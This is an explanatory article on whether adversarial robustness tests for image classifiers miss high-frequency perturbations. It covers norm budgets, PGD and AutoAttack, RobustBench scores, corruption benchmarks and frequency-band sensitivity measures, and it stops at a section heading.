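# Do adversarial robustness evaluations miss high-frequency input perturbations?

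## What is a robustness evaluation, and what does "high-frequency" mean?

An adversarial robustness evaluation measures how often a machine-learning model makes mistakes when someone slightly changes its inputs, usually to cause a mistake. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a deep network can misclassify an image after a change that people hardly notice, and that the same change can fool a second network trained on different data. Since then researchers have built attacks that look for such changes, defences against the attacks, and tests of the defences. The tests now matter outside the laboratory too, because the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems (*Evaluating the Evaluators*, 2025).

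Such a test measures robustness only to the changes it includes. One worry is that the usual tests miss "high-frequency" changes. This is hard to assess because people use the term to mean either fine detail in the image or fast change in the network's output.

### Perturbations, budgets and the worst case

A classifier takes an input x, here an image written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, scores each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is small when the network gives the correct label y a high probability and large when it doesn't. A perturbation is a change δ added to the input, giving x + δ. If δ is small and the network misclassifies x + δ, then x + δ is an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that some papers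 also require the network to classify the original x correctly.

Evaluations commonly use one of two norms to measure whether a perturbation δ is small. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. The L∞ norm is the largest change at any single pixel. A test sets a budget ε, and the allowed set contains every δ whose norm is at most ε. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used L∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. A budget of 8/255 allows each pixel to change by up to eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

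L2 and L∞ budgets permit different changes to an image. Changing every pixel of a 32×32 greyscale image by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 norm of 32 × 8/255, or about 1. A change with the same L2 norm in a single pixel can turn that pixel from black to white. An L2 budget of slightly more than 1 permits both changes, while an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits only the first.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack and allowed set. Worst-case robustness is what that share would be if every input received the most damaging perturbation in the set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the corresponding problem for the loss as

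E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all δ in the allowed set S,

where E is the average over inputs and their labels. The loss stands in for the count of errors because it changes gradually, which gives an attack something to climb. One can also turn the question round and ask for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Its length is the margin of that input.

This maximum is usually impossible to compute exactly for a deep network, so evaluations estimate it by running an attack. Finding an adversarial example proves that the network fails on that input, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Robust accuracy can therefore overestimate worst-case robustness but not underestimate it, as long as the attack stays within the allowed set.

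### How attacks search

The simplest attack takes one step. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction (brighter or darker) that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed moving every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

They called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. With a large budget of ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of one of their networks to 89.4% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

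Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step several times at a smaller size. It changes each pixel by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and moves again. Whenever the perturbation leaves the allowed set, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point, which for an L∞ budget means clipping each pixel's change to at most ε. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses typical current settings of ten steps, each of size 2.5ε/10. Without clipping, these steps could change a pixel by up to 2.5ε in total, well over the budget. Benchmarks often use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

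Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD finds the worst perturbation by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence about what gradient methods can reach, but weaker evidence that no worse perturbation exists. They granted that isolated maxima with much higher loss might remain.

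At each update, adversarial training perturbs the training images with an attack such as PGD, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In the 2014 MNIST experiment, training with FGSM cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on random noise, adding or subtracting ε at each pixel, and the error rate was still 86.2%. The noise was as large as the attack at every pixel, so the difference came from the arrangement of the signs. Later work found FGSM training too weak, and Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD instead.

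### Fine detail in the image

The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites an image or a perturbation as a sum of striped waves, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of cycles it completes per image. On a 32×32 image, the lowest-frequency wave has zero cycles and is a uniform grey. The highest-frequency wave has 16 cycles both across and down, so neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark like a checkerboard.

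An image rebuilt from only its low-frequency waves shows soft blobs of light and shade, while one rebuilt from only its high-frequency waves shows faint outlines and texture. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses, also splits an image into waves, but it uses only cosines and produces real numbers, whereas the Fourier transform produces complex ones. Researchers can use either transform to confine a perturbation to a chosen frequency band.

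"High" is a relative term here. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, averaged the spectra of the CIFAR-10 validation images and found most of the strength at low frequencies. Random pixel noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, but they counted it as a high-frequency corruption because it has much more fine detail than a photograph. Published spectra of perturbations can be relative too. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* rescales each model's spectrum to run from 0 to 1, which makes the shapes comparable but removes information about overall strength.

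Neither the L2 nor the L∞ norm penalises fine detail as such. The Fourier transform, with suitable scaling, preserves the L2 norm, so a perturbation's L2 size depends on the magnitudes of its Fourier coefficients and not on their frequencies. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows both a uniform brightening of 8/255 and a checkerboard that alternately raises and lowers pixels by 8/255.

### Fast change in the output

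Function frequency is a property of the classifier that describes how its output varies as the input moves from some image along a straight line through the space of all images. The frequency along that line is low if the output changes slowly and high if it swings up and down within a short distance. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, call this response frequency to distinguish it from image frequency. They note that a function with strong high response frequencies might change its output a great deal after a small change to one pixel, and give adversarial examples as an instance.

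That remark makes the two meanings easy to confuse, and so does some of the literature. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) notes that researchers have reported "spectral bias", the tendency of networks to fit low frequencies before high ones, for both kinds of frequency. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) clearly mean the second kind in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, where low-frequency functions "vary globally without local fluctuations".

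Measuring function frequency in full is infeasible because the number of possible frequencies grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, instead sampled it along lines between images. They blended one test image into another in 50 to 100 even steps, recorded the network's class probabilities at each step, took the one-dimensional Fourier transform of these probabilities, and computed the share of its strength at frequencies above a threshold. But a line between two photographs runs mostly in directions of low spatial frequency, because photographs consist mostly of low spatial frequencies. A network could therefore look smooth along these lines but not in a direction of high spatial frequency, such as a checkerboard pattern.

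The same group also built a test function that sets the two frequencies independently. Up to a constant and a scale factor, it is sin(2πf⟨x, F⟩), where F is a wave pattern with a chosen spatial frequency and ⟨x, F⟩ measures how much of that pattern the image x contains. The number f sets how fast the output oscillates as the amount of the pattern grows. Either frequency can therefore be high while the other is low.

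### A checkerboard classifier

A simple classifier for 32×32 grey images could give each of the 1024 pixels a weight of +1 or −1, alternating like the squares of a checkerboard. Its score is the weighted sum of the pixel values, with a positive score meaning class A and a negative score class B. In most photographs neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, so their contributions nearly cancel and the score stays small.

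Suppose we brighten every pixel with weight +1 by 8/255 and darken every pixel with weight −1 by the same amount, ignoring pixels already at black or white. Each change raises the score by 8/255, for a total increase of 1024 × 8/255, or about 32. This is the largest increase possible within the L∞ budget, and FGSM finds it in a single step because the gradient of the score is the list of weights. Brightening the whole image uniformly by 8/255 instead leaves the score unchanged, because the increases from 512 pixels cancel the decreases from the other 512.

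In terms of spatial frequency, this classifier responds only to the finest pattern the image can hold. In terms of function frequency, it is as smooth as a non-constant function can be, because its score changes linearly along any line through input space and never oscillates. The score is steep in one direction, but steepness is different from oscillation, since multiplying all the weights by ten would make the slope ten times steeper without adding any oscillation.

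The reverse case, where the function frequency is high and the relevant spatial frequency is zero, is just as easy to build. Suppose the score is sin(2π · 50 · m), where m is the mean brightness of the image. A checkerboard perturbation doesn't change m, so fine detail has no effect on this classifier. But gradually brightening the whole image by 8/255 takes the score through more than one and a half cycles, and the predicted class flips at least three times along the way.

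Real networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the linear picture applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on piecewise linear networks and found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different linear pieces, and that the piece changes more often in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The checkerboard classifier is therefore not an accurate model of a deep network, but it does show that smoothness alone gives no protection and that a network's function frequency doesn't determine which spatial frequencies can fool it.

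### Three ways to miss a perturbation

An evaluation can miss a perturbation because the allowed set excludes it, and a stronger attack cannot fix this. Suppose a test permits only uniform changes of brightness. The checkerboard classifier passes because these changes never affect its score. The test correctly shows that the classifier is robust to those changes, but it doesn't show whether it is robust to others. Norm budgets have the same limitation on a larger scale. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" and say that robustness within it does not imply robustness under more realistic conditions, though they think failure within it almost certainly implies failure elsewhere.

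The search can also fail to find a perturbation that is in the set. If we round the checkerboard classifier's score to the nearest whole number before computing the loss, the score becomes a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow, however many steps it takes, even though the checkerboard perturbation still moves the score by about 32. This is called gradient masking, and an attacker can get round it by choosing a different loss or by querying the classifier's outputs directly. Search failures also occur in practice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, even though the original evaluations had tried attacks tailored to the defence. Five years later, *Position* (2025) argued that non-rigorous evaluations still often hinder progress on small perturbations.

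Finally, a test may draw perturbations at random and rarely hit the damaging one. Adding or subtracting 8/255 at each pixel by coin flip typically moves the checkerboard classifier's score by about 1, while the matching pattern moves it by 32. This ratio is the square root of 1024, the number of input dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for linear classifiers with d inputs, noise in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the smallest damaging perturbation to change the prediction, and that much the same holds for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly. Searching for the worst perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions lowers the factor to √(d/m), so a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions lowers it to 10. Frequency bands are not random subspaces, so this factor need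 not apply to them. For the checkerboard classifier, a search through every spatial frequency except the highest covers 1023 of the 1024 dimensions but does not move the score at all, whatever the budget.

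## Which perturbations do robustness tests apply, and which frequencies do they contain?

Most robustness tests for image classifiers apply either a fixed list of corruptions or the most damaging perturbation an attack can find within a limit on its norm. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of test in *Beyond Accuracy* to compare 326 ImageNet models. They measured adversarial robustness with the FGSM and PGD attacks, and robustness to corruptions with ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded ImageNet photographs. They divided each result by the model's accuracy on clean images, so a model didn't look robust merely because it was accurate. Other tests shift, mask or warp the image, or limit the perturbation by a measure of what people notice instead of by its norm.

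All of these tests change images, so "frequency" in what follows means spatial frequency, and "high-frequency" means fine detail.

### Corruption sets

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, distort test images with noise, blur, fog, JPEG compression and similar effects, at five levels of severity. The designers chose the distortions in advance and randomized details such as the noise at each pixel, without searching for a worst case. The score is an average over all distortions and severities.

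Yin and colleagues measured the frequencies in each CIFAR-10-C corruption. They subtracted the original image from the corrupted one, took the Fourier transform of the difference, and averaged the magnitudes over the validation images. Noise had a flat spectrum, while fog and contrast changes had most of their strength at low frequencies. Many of the blurs had a relatively large share at high frequencies, because blurring removes fine detail and the difference between the two images consists largely of that detail.

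They also computed the share of each corruption's energy (the sum of its squared Fourier magnitudes) that passes a high-pass filter. On a 32×32 image, the filter keeps every wave with at least three cycles across and at least three down. These waves make up 27 × 27 = 729 of the 1024 frequencies, so noise with equal energy at every frequency has a "high-frequency" share of about 71%. But the filter discards vertical stripes one pixel wide, because they have 16 cycles across and none down. The measure can separate fog from noise, but a corruption can score well on it without containing much of the finest detail.

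Corruption sets include high-frequency perturbations, and conventionally trained networks lose accuracy on them. One with 96% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images scored 95% under brightness changes and 90% under fog, but 70% under speckle noise, 68% under shot noise and 54% under impulse noise. Frequency can't fully explain these differences, since the same network scored 81% under motion blur and 57% under glass blur. There is also no common scale for the severity of different corruptions.

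Training a network on one perturbation can make it less robust to another with the same spectrum. In a further experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as the fog corruption at every frequency. Accuracy under the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. The two perturbations differ because the waves in fog line up in a way that the waves in noise do not. So a test that includes one low-frequency perturbation does not show how a network handles low-frequency perturbations in general. It is less clear whether this holds as strongly for high frequencies. Yin and colleagues suspected that low frequencies are a special case, because they make up most of a photograph and a network cannot easily learn to ignore them.

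ImageNet-3DCC, a 2022 successor to ImageNet-C, uses scene geometry to make the corruptions more realistic. Its twelve types include near and far focus, depth-dependent fog, low light, camera motion and video compression. These probably cover a similar mixture of slow changes in brightness and losses of fine detail, but again without a search for the worst case.

### Norm budgets and Parseval's identity

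Norm-bounded tests don't list perturbations, and an attack may use anything that fits the budget. Neither norm penalises fine detail, and for the L2 norm Parseval's identity makes this exact. For an N×N perturbation δ with Fourier coefficients δ̂(u, v),

Σ δ(i, j)² = (1/N²) Σ |δ̂(u, v)|².

The left side is the squared L2 norm. The right side adds up the squared magnitudes of all the waves, weighting every frequency equally. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can therefore use all of it on a single wave of any frequency, or divide it among waves in any way.

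For an L∞ budget, consider the wave

δ(i, j) = ε · cos(2π(ui + vj)/N).

A cosine never exceeds 1, so no pixel changes by more than ε, and the wave fits the budget for every choice of u and v. An attacker can make the component at the chosen frequency a little larger by using a square wave, which moves each pixel by the full ε, up where the cosine is positive and down where it is negative. On a 32×32 greyscale image with ε = 8/255, that component can reach an L2 norm of between 0.9 and 1, depending on the frequency. The L∞ budget therefore treats frequencies almost as evenly as the L2 budget does.

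Norm-bounded tests therefore allow perturbations in every frequency band. An attack may still concentrate on some bands, because it follows the classifier's gradient. The same budget also allows a larger change, relative to the image, at some frequencies than at others. Photographs are strongest at low frequencies, so a wave that makes little relative difference there may be stronger than everything the photograph contains at the highest frequencies.

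### Why random noise says little about the worst direction

A noise test can miss a weakness at one frequency even though noise contains every frequency. Coin-flip noise typically moves the checkerboard classifier's score by only about 1, while the matching pattern moves it by 32.

The difference comes from how the two patterns distribute energy across frequencies. They have the same L2 norm, so by Parseval's identity they have the same total energy in the frequency domain. The checkerboard puts all of it into one frequency, while the coin-flip pattern spreads it over 1024, leaving the checkerboard's frequency with on average 1/1024 of the energy and about 1/32 of the amplitude. Noise therefore does test high frequencies, but each one very weakly.

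Trying more random patterns hardly helps. The score changes closely follow a bell curve, so the best of a million draws would typically move the score by about 5. Making the noise stronger isn't a practical fix either, because a typical coin-flip pattern would need an amplitude of 32 × 8/255, or 256/255, to match the checkerboard's effect. That is more than the whole range from black to white.

### Shifts, masks and perceptual budgets

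Some tests move the contents of the image instead of adding a pattern to it. They shift, rotate or warp it within set limits, and look for the worst setting by trying a grid of values, by random draws or by following gradients. Such a change is still a perturbation δ, the moved image minus the original, and for a shift its spectrum is easy to work out. Shifting an N×N image sideways by s pixels, with the pixels that leave on one side re-entering on the other, gives a difference whose strength at u cycles across is

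2 · |sin(πus/N)|

times the strength of the image at that frequency. For a one-pixel shift on a 32×32 image, the factor is about 0.2 at one cycle and 2 at sixteen cycles. The perturbation consists of the image's own frequencies, weighted towards the fine ones.

A shift like this generally exceeds the norm budgets. Moving the edge between a black area and a white one by one pixel changes the pixels along it by 1 on a 0-to-1 scale, about 32 times the L∞ budget of 8/255. The norm-bounded test allows perturbations at every frequency the shift contains, but not at that strength.

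Masks and inserted objects cover part of the picture. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 models with two types of geometric mask, with objects from COCO (a set of everyday photographs) and with random perturbations. The two types of mask fooled the models 45% and 49% of the time on average, the objects 23% and the random perturbations 8%. These averages depend on how strong the testers made each change, so they don't show that masks generally fool models more often than noise does. The low figure for random perturbations fits the argument about random directions. A mask contains low frequencies from its area and high frequencies from its sharp edges.

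Researchers have also assembled collections of "unforeseen" attacks, which a defence did not train against. Many of these take a distortion such as fog, snow or JPEG compression and use an optimiser to choose the details that do the most harm. Perceptual attacks still have a budget but measure it differently, often as the distance between the features that a trained network computes from the original and perturbed images. Nothing like Parseval's identity holds for such a distance, so a perceptual budget can favour some frequencies in a way that the L2 norm cannot. The more strongly the network responds to fine patterns, the smaller a high-frequency perturbation must be to stay within the budget.

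| Family | Allowed set | Search | Spatial frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption sets (CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-3DCC) | A list of distortions, each at five severities | None; settings are fixed or random | In CIFAR-10-C, noise is level, many blurs are relatively high, and fog and contrast are low (Yin and colleagues) |
| L2 budget | Every δ with an L2 norm of at most ε | Optimised | Any, with the same budget for each |
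| L∞ budget | Every δ that changes no pixel by more than ε | Optimised | Any, with nearly the same budget for each |
| Spatial transformations | Shifts, rotations and warps within set limits | Grid, random or optimised | Those of the image itself; for small shifts, weighted towards the high ones |
| Masks and inserted objects | Chosen shapes or objects placed over the image | Usually fixed or random | Low from the covered area, high from its edges |
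| Unforeseen attacks | The adjustable details of a distortion such as fog or snow | Optimised | Depends on the distortion |
| Perceptual attacks | Every δ within a set feature distance | Optimised | Depends on the network that measures the distance |

### AutoAttack

An allowed set that treats all frequencies evenly is of little use if the attack searches it badly. The tester must choose a step size for PGD, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. To remove such choices, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks.

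Two of them use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The initial step size is 2ε, so a single step can cross the whole allowed set. Auto-PGD then reviews the step size at checkpoints, which for a 100-iteration run fall at iterations 22, 41, 57 and 70, then closer together. It halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed.

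One Auto-PGD run maximises the usual cross-entropy loss. This loss has a weakness, because its gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is extremely confident, and computer rounding can turn it into exactly zero. Someone could cause this simply by multiplying all the class scores by a large number, which changes no prediction. Croce and Hein therefore gave the other Auto-PGD attack a loss that such rescaling doesn't affect, the difference of logits ratio:

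DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)).

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, the maximum is over all the other classes, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator measures the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ratio unchanged because the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time and tries nine of them.

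The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and also tries nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes in square patches, queries the network for its new scores, and keeps the changes that help the attack, using up to 5,000 queries. None of the four attacks filters its perturbations by frequency.

In the standard mode, the attacks run one after another, and each gets only the images on which the earlier ones failed. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example in *RobustBench* with 50 CIFAR-10 images and two of the attacks. The network classified 46 images correctly before any attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss made it misclassify 19 of them, leaving 27, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss made it misclassify one more. Robust accuracy was therefore 26 out of 50, or 52%, compared with 58%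 under an ordinary PGD attack.

On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack nearly always gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. Still, Croce and Hein described it as a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack. Some evaluators run only part of it. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB as too weak to matter for its models and attacked only a quarter of the test images, which gave scores about half a point above the official ones. Hesse and colleagues used a simpler measure based on FGSM and PGD, and reached very similar conclusions about their 326 models when they checked it against AutoAttack.

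### RobustBench and its current scores

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with separate rankings for corruptions. If someone lowers a model's robust accuracy with a better attack, the maintainers add the new score. They accept only defences that have generally non-zero gradients and that classify inputs without randomness or an optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often appear robust because of gradient masking.

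The norm-bounded rankings for CIFAR-10 use fixed budgets of 0.5 in the L2 norm and 8/255 in the L∞ norm. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes them all equally can change each by only about 2.3/255 under the L2 budget.

| Ranking | Budget | Leading robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 0.00% |
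| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | not listed |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10-C | corruptions | 92.78% | 96.56% | 73.46% |
| ImageNet-C | corruptions | 67.55% | 81.38% | 39.48% |

These scores come from the model list that Croce and colleagues maintain. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the same models first in the L∞ rankings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* counted 98 models in the CIFAR-10 L∞ ranking, all dated between 2018 and 2024. The top score in that ranking has risen by about seven points since June 2021, when it was 66.56%.

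The last column shows that a corruption score is a poor predictor of worst-case accuracy. The same ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 73% of corrupted images correctly but none of the images that AutoAttack perturbs within the L∞ budget. Corruptions are often larger and more visible than the attack's changes, but they are not optimized to fool the network. The network that ranks first on corruptions also differs from the one that ranks first on attacks, and adversarial training can make a network less accurate on images with added fog.

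### Are AutoAttack's perturbations too easy to detect?

Attacks inside an evenly weighted budget can still produce perturbations with a recognisable spectrum. In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and trained simple detectors, such as a random forest, to distinguish attacked images from clean ones by their Fourier magnitudes. At ε = 8/255, AutoAttack fooled the network every time, and the detector caught every attacked image.

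Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) used this to argue against the benchmark in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*. They multiplied an attack's success rate by the share of attacked images that the detector missed, and called the result success under detection. On CIFAR-10, with a random forest given only the images as the detector, AutoAttack scored 0%. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, two older methods that look for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, scored 53% and 43%. On downscaled ImageNet images, AutoAttack's score fell from 11% at 32×32 pixels to 4% at 64×64. They concluded that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong and that results on small images may not carry over to images of the size used in practice.

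AutoAttack fooled the classifier on 100% of images at both sizes, but it evaded the detector less often at the higher resolution. This is probably because an L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so a larger image can hold a perturbation with more total energy, which is easier to detect. Attacks that stop at the smallest sufficient change don't add this extra energy, and their success under detection stayed much steadier.

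The detection results also depend on the budget and the attack. In the 2021 experiments, AutoAttack still fooled an ordinary network on 99.9% of ImageNet images when ε was reduced to 1/255, and the detector now missed 44% of the attacked images. A budget of 8/255 is far more than an attacker needs against such a network. Budgets of that size are meant for adversarially trained networks, which neither group of experiments used. Detection also varied across the four attacks. On CIFAR-10, a detector that used only the images had an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, of 94 and 91 for the two Auto-PGD attacks but only 60 for FAB and 64 for Square Attack. If half the images are clean, flagging every image as an attack scores 67.

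Success under detection does not count false alarms. On ImageNet at 8/255, the detector missed only 0.7% of attacked images, but its F1 score was 87. If the test set had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector also flagged almost 30% of the clean ones, which would make it hard to use in practice.

Even a perfect detector wouldn't change what the benchmark measures. A classifier that changes its prediction when each pixel moves by at most 8/255 isn't robust to that perturbation, whether or not another program can detect the change. A Fourier signature also doesn't show that the image now depicts something else, since a computer can detect patterns that make no difference to what a person sees.

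Detectability matters for realism because someone who runs a classifier behind a detector wants to know how often an attack gets past both, and RobustBench scores don't measure that. But AutoAttack's 0% success rate comes from an attack that didn't try to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for perturbations that fool the classifier while keeping an ordinary-looking spectrum. Yin and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that the statistics of adversarial perturbations depend on how the adversary makes them, and that overlooking this had led to many false claims about detection.

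## How is a network's sensitivity measured one frequency band at a time?

A robust accuracy score pools all spatial frequencies, so when a network fails under AutoAttack, the score doesn't show whether a gradual change in brightness or a fine grain caused the error. Researchers also test spatial frequencies separately. They add a single wave to the image, confine an attack to a band, measure the size of the smallest change within a band that causes an error, or compute the spectrum of the loss gradient. These methods can give different results for the same network, because only some of them search for the worst perturbation, and because the gradient describes the loss only close to the image.

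### Adding a single wave

The Fourier heat map of Yin and colleagues shows a network's error rate for each frequency. The tester takes a wave U with an L2 norm of 1 and adds it to the test images at a fixed strength c:

x + r · c · U,

where r is +1 or −1 at random. Each colour channel receives the wave separately. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) writes the wave as a cosine, which for an N×N image amounts to

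U(i, j) = A · cos(2π(ui + vj)/N − φ).

Here u and v are the numbers of cycles across and down the image, φ sets the position of the bright stripes, and the amplitude A is chosen to give the perturbation the required norm. The error rate on the perturbed images determines the colour of one cell in the map. The tester repeats this for every frequency, with the lowest at the centre of the map. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) had already tested networks with single waves and used them to build universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images.

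Yin and colleagues used waves with a norm of c = 4 on CIFAR-10. Spread over 32×32 pixels, that is a typical change of 4/32 per pixel, or about 32/255, which is four times the usual L∞ budget. On ImageNet they used 15.7, or about 18/255 per pixel. *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms* (2020) raised the norm to 8 because this made the differences between models easier to see. A heat map depends on the chosen norm, because a weak enough wave leaves every cell at roughly the clean error rate and a strong enough one makes the network fail in nearly every cell.

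The heat map also involves no search for the r and φ that cause the most errors. At c = 4, the highest-frequency wave moves the checkerboard classifier's score up or down by 4 × 32 = 128, which is far larger than an ordinary photograph's score. An upward move puts every image in class A, which is an error only for the images from class B. Since r is random, the map shows an error rate of about 50% at this frequency, whereas an attacker who chose r for each image would reach 100%. The choice of φ matters too, because a classifier may respond to stripes in one position but not to the same stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle.

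### Confining an attack to a band

An attacker who may use only some frequencies can still search for the worst combination of them. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, adapted PGD for this purpose and called the result DCT-PGD. At each iteration it computes the loss gradient g = ∇ₓL, applies the discrete cosine transform D, multiplies the coefficients by a mask M that is 1 for the permitted frequencies and 0 for the others, and transforms back:

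g_M = D⁻¹(M ⊙ D(g)),

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The attack then takes a step of size α, which is

α · g_M / ‖g_M‖₂ for an L2 budget, and

α · sign(g_M) for an L∞ budget.

(The paper's final update formulas put the mask inside the transform, but its derivation applies the mask to the coefficients, as described here.) The rest works as in ordinary PGD.

Maiya and colleagues numbered the frequencies from 0 to 63, called 0 to 32 low and 33 to 63 high, and attacked either one frequency at a time or one of sixteen equal ranges. To attack the ranges, they added the same masking to AutoAttack. This gives a robust accuracy for each band, though, as usual, a failed search doesn't prove the band is safe.

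A 4×4 image is large enough to show the masking. Suppose the loss depends only on the left-hand column of pixels, so that every row of the gradient is (4, 0, 0, 0). Because the rows are identical, only the patterns that vary across the image and not down it have non-zero coefficients. From uniform brightness to the finest stripes, these are 4.00, 5.23, 4.00 and 2.16. If the mask keeps only the second, a gradual change from light on the left to dark on the right, every row of the masked gradient is

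(1.71, 0.71, −0.71, −1.71).

The attack now also changes three columns that have no effect on the loss, because this wave cannot brighten the left-hand column alone. Dividing by the norm, 5.23, gives an L2 step of α times (0.33, 0.14, −0.14, −0.33) in each row. To first order, this step raises the loss by 5.23α, compared with 8α for an unrestricted step of the same length.

Many other frequency-based attacks mask the image instead of the gradient. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) write the general form of these attacks as the gradient of L(D⁻¹ mask(D(x + δ)), y). With a fixed mask of zeros and ones, the chain rule again gives a masked gradient, but the attack evaluates it at the filtered image. If the mask keeps only high frequencies, the gradient describes how the network responds to faint outlines on an almost blank background, which may differ from how it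 responds to the photograph.

Kouni and colleagues object that such attacks do not necessarily solve a maximisation problem that accounts for the transform, and that the usual norm limits don't match the transform's geometry. The second objection is weak for an L2 attack with the DCT, since the DCT preserves the L2 norm, but stronger for an L∞ attack.

### The smallest perturbation in a band

A fixed budget only shows whether an attack succeeded on each image. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured how large a perturbation has to be. For a subspace S, such as all combinations of the waves in one band, the margin of x in S is

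min ‖δ‖₂, over all δ in S for which x + δ and x get different classes.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimated the margin in S with a version of DeepFool that changes the image only within S. The attack treats the decision boundary as flat near the current image, steps to that flat boundary, and repeats until the class changes. The length of the resulting perturbation is an upper limit on the true margin, since a shorter one may exist. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also let pixel values go below black and above white, because they wanted to measure the distance to the boundary, not produce a usable image. When the measured margin is large, the perturbed image may therefore have pixel values that a real image file can't store.

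For CIFAR-10, they defined the bands by sliding an 8×8 square of coefficients along the diagonal of the 32×32 DCT in steps of two, which gives thirteen overlapping bands. The diagonal misses patterns such as fine vertical stripes, which have high horizontal frequency but zero vertical frequency, so they also tried squares from the rest of the DCT and found similar trends.

For a linear classifier with weights w and a decision boundary at a score of zero, the margin has an exact formula:

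|w · x| / ‖P_S w‖₂,

where P_S w is the part of w that lies in S. In any band that includes the highest frequency, an image to which the checkerboard classifier gives a score of 3.2 has a margin of 3.2/32, or 0.1. In every other band P_S w is zero, and no perturbation of any size changes the class.

### The spectrum of the gradient

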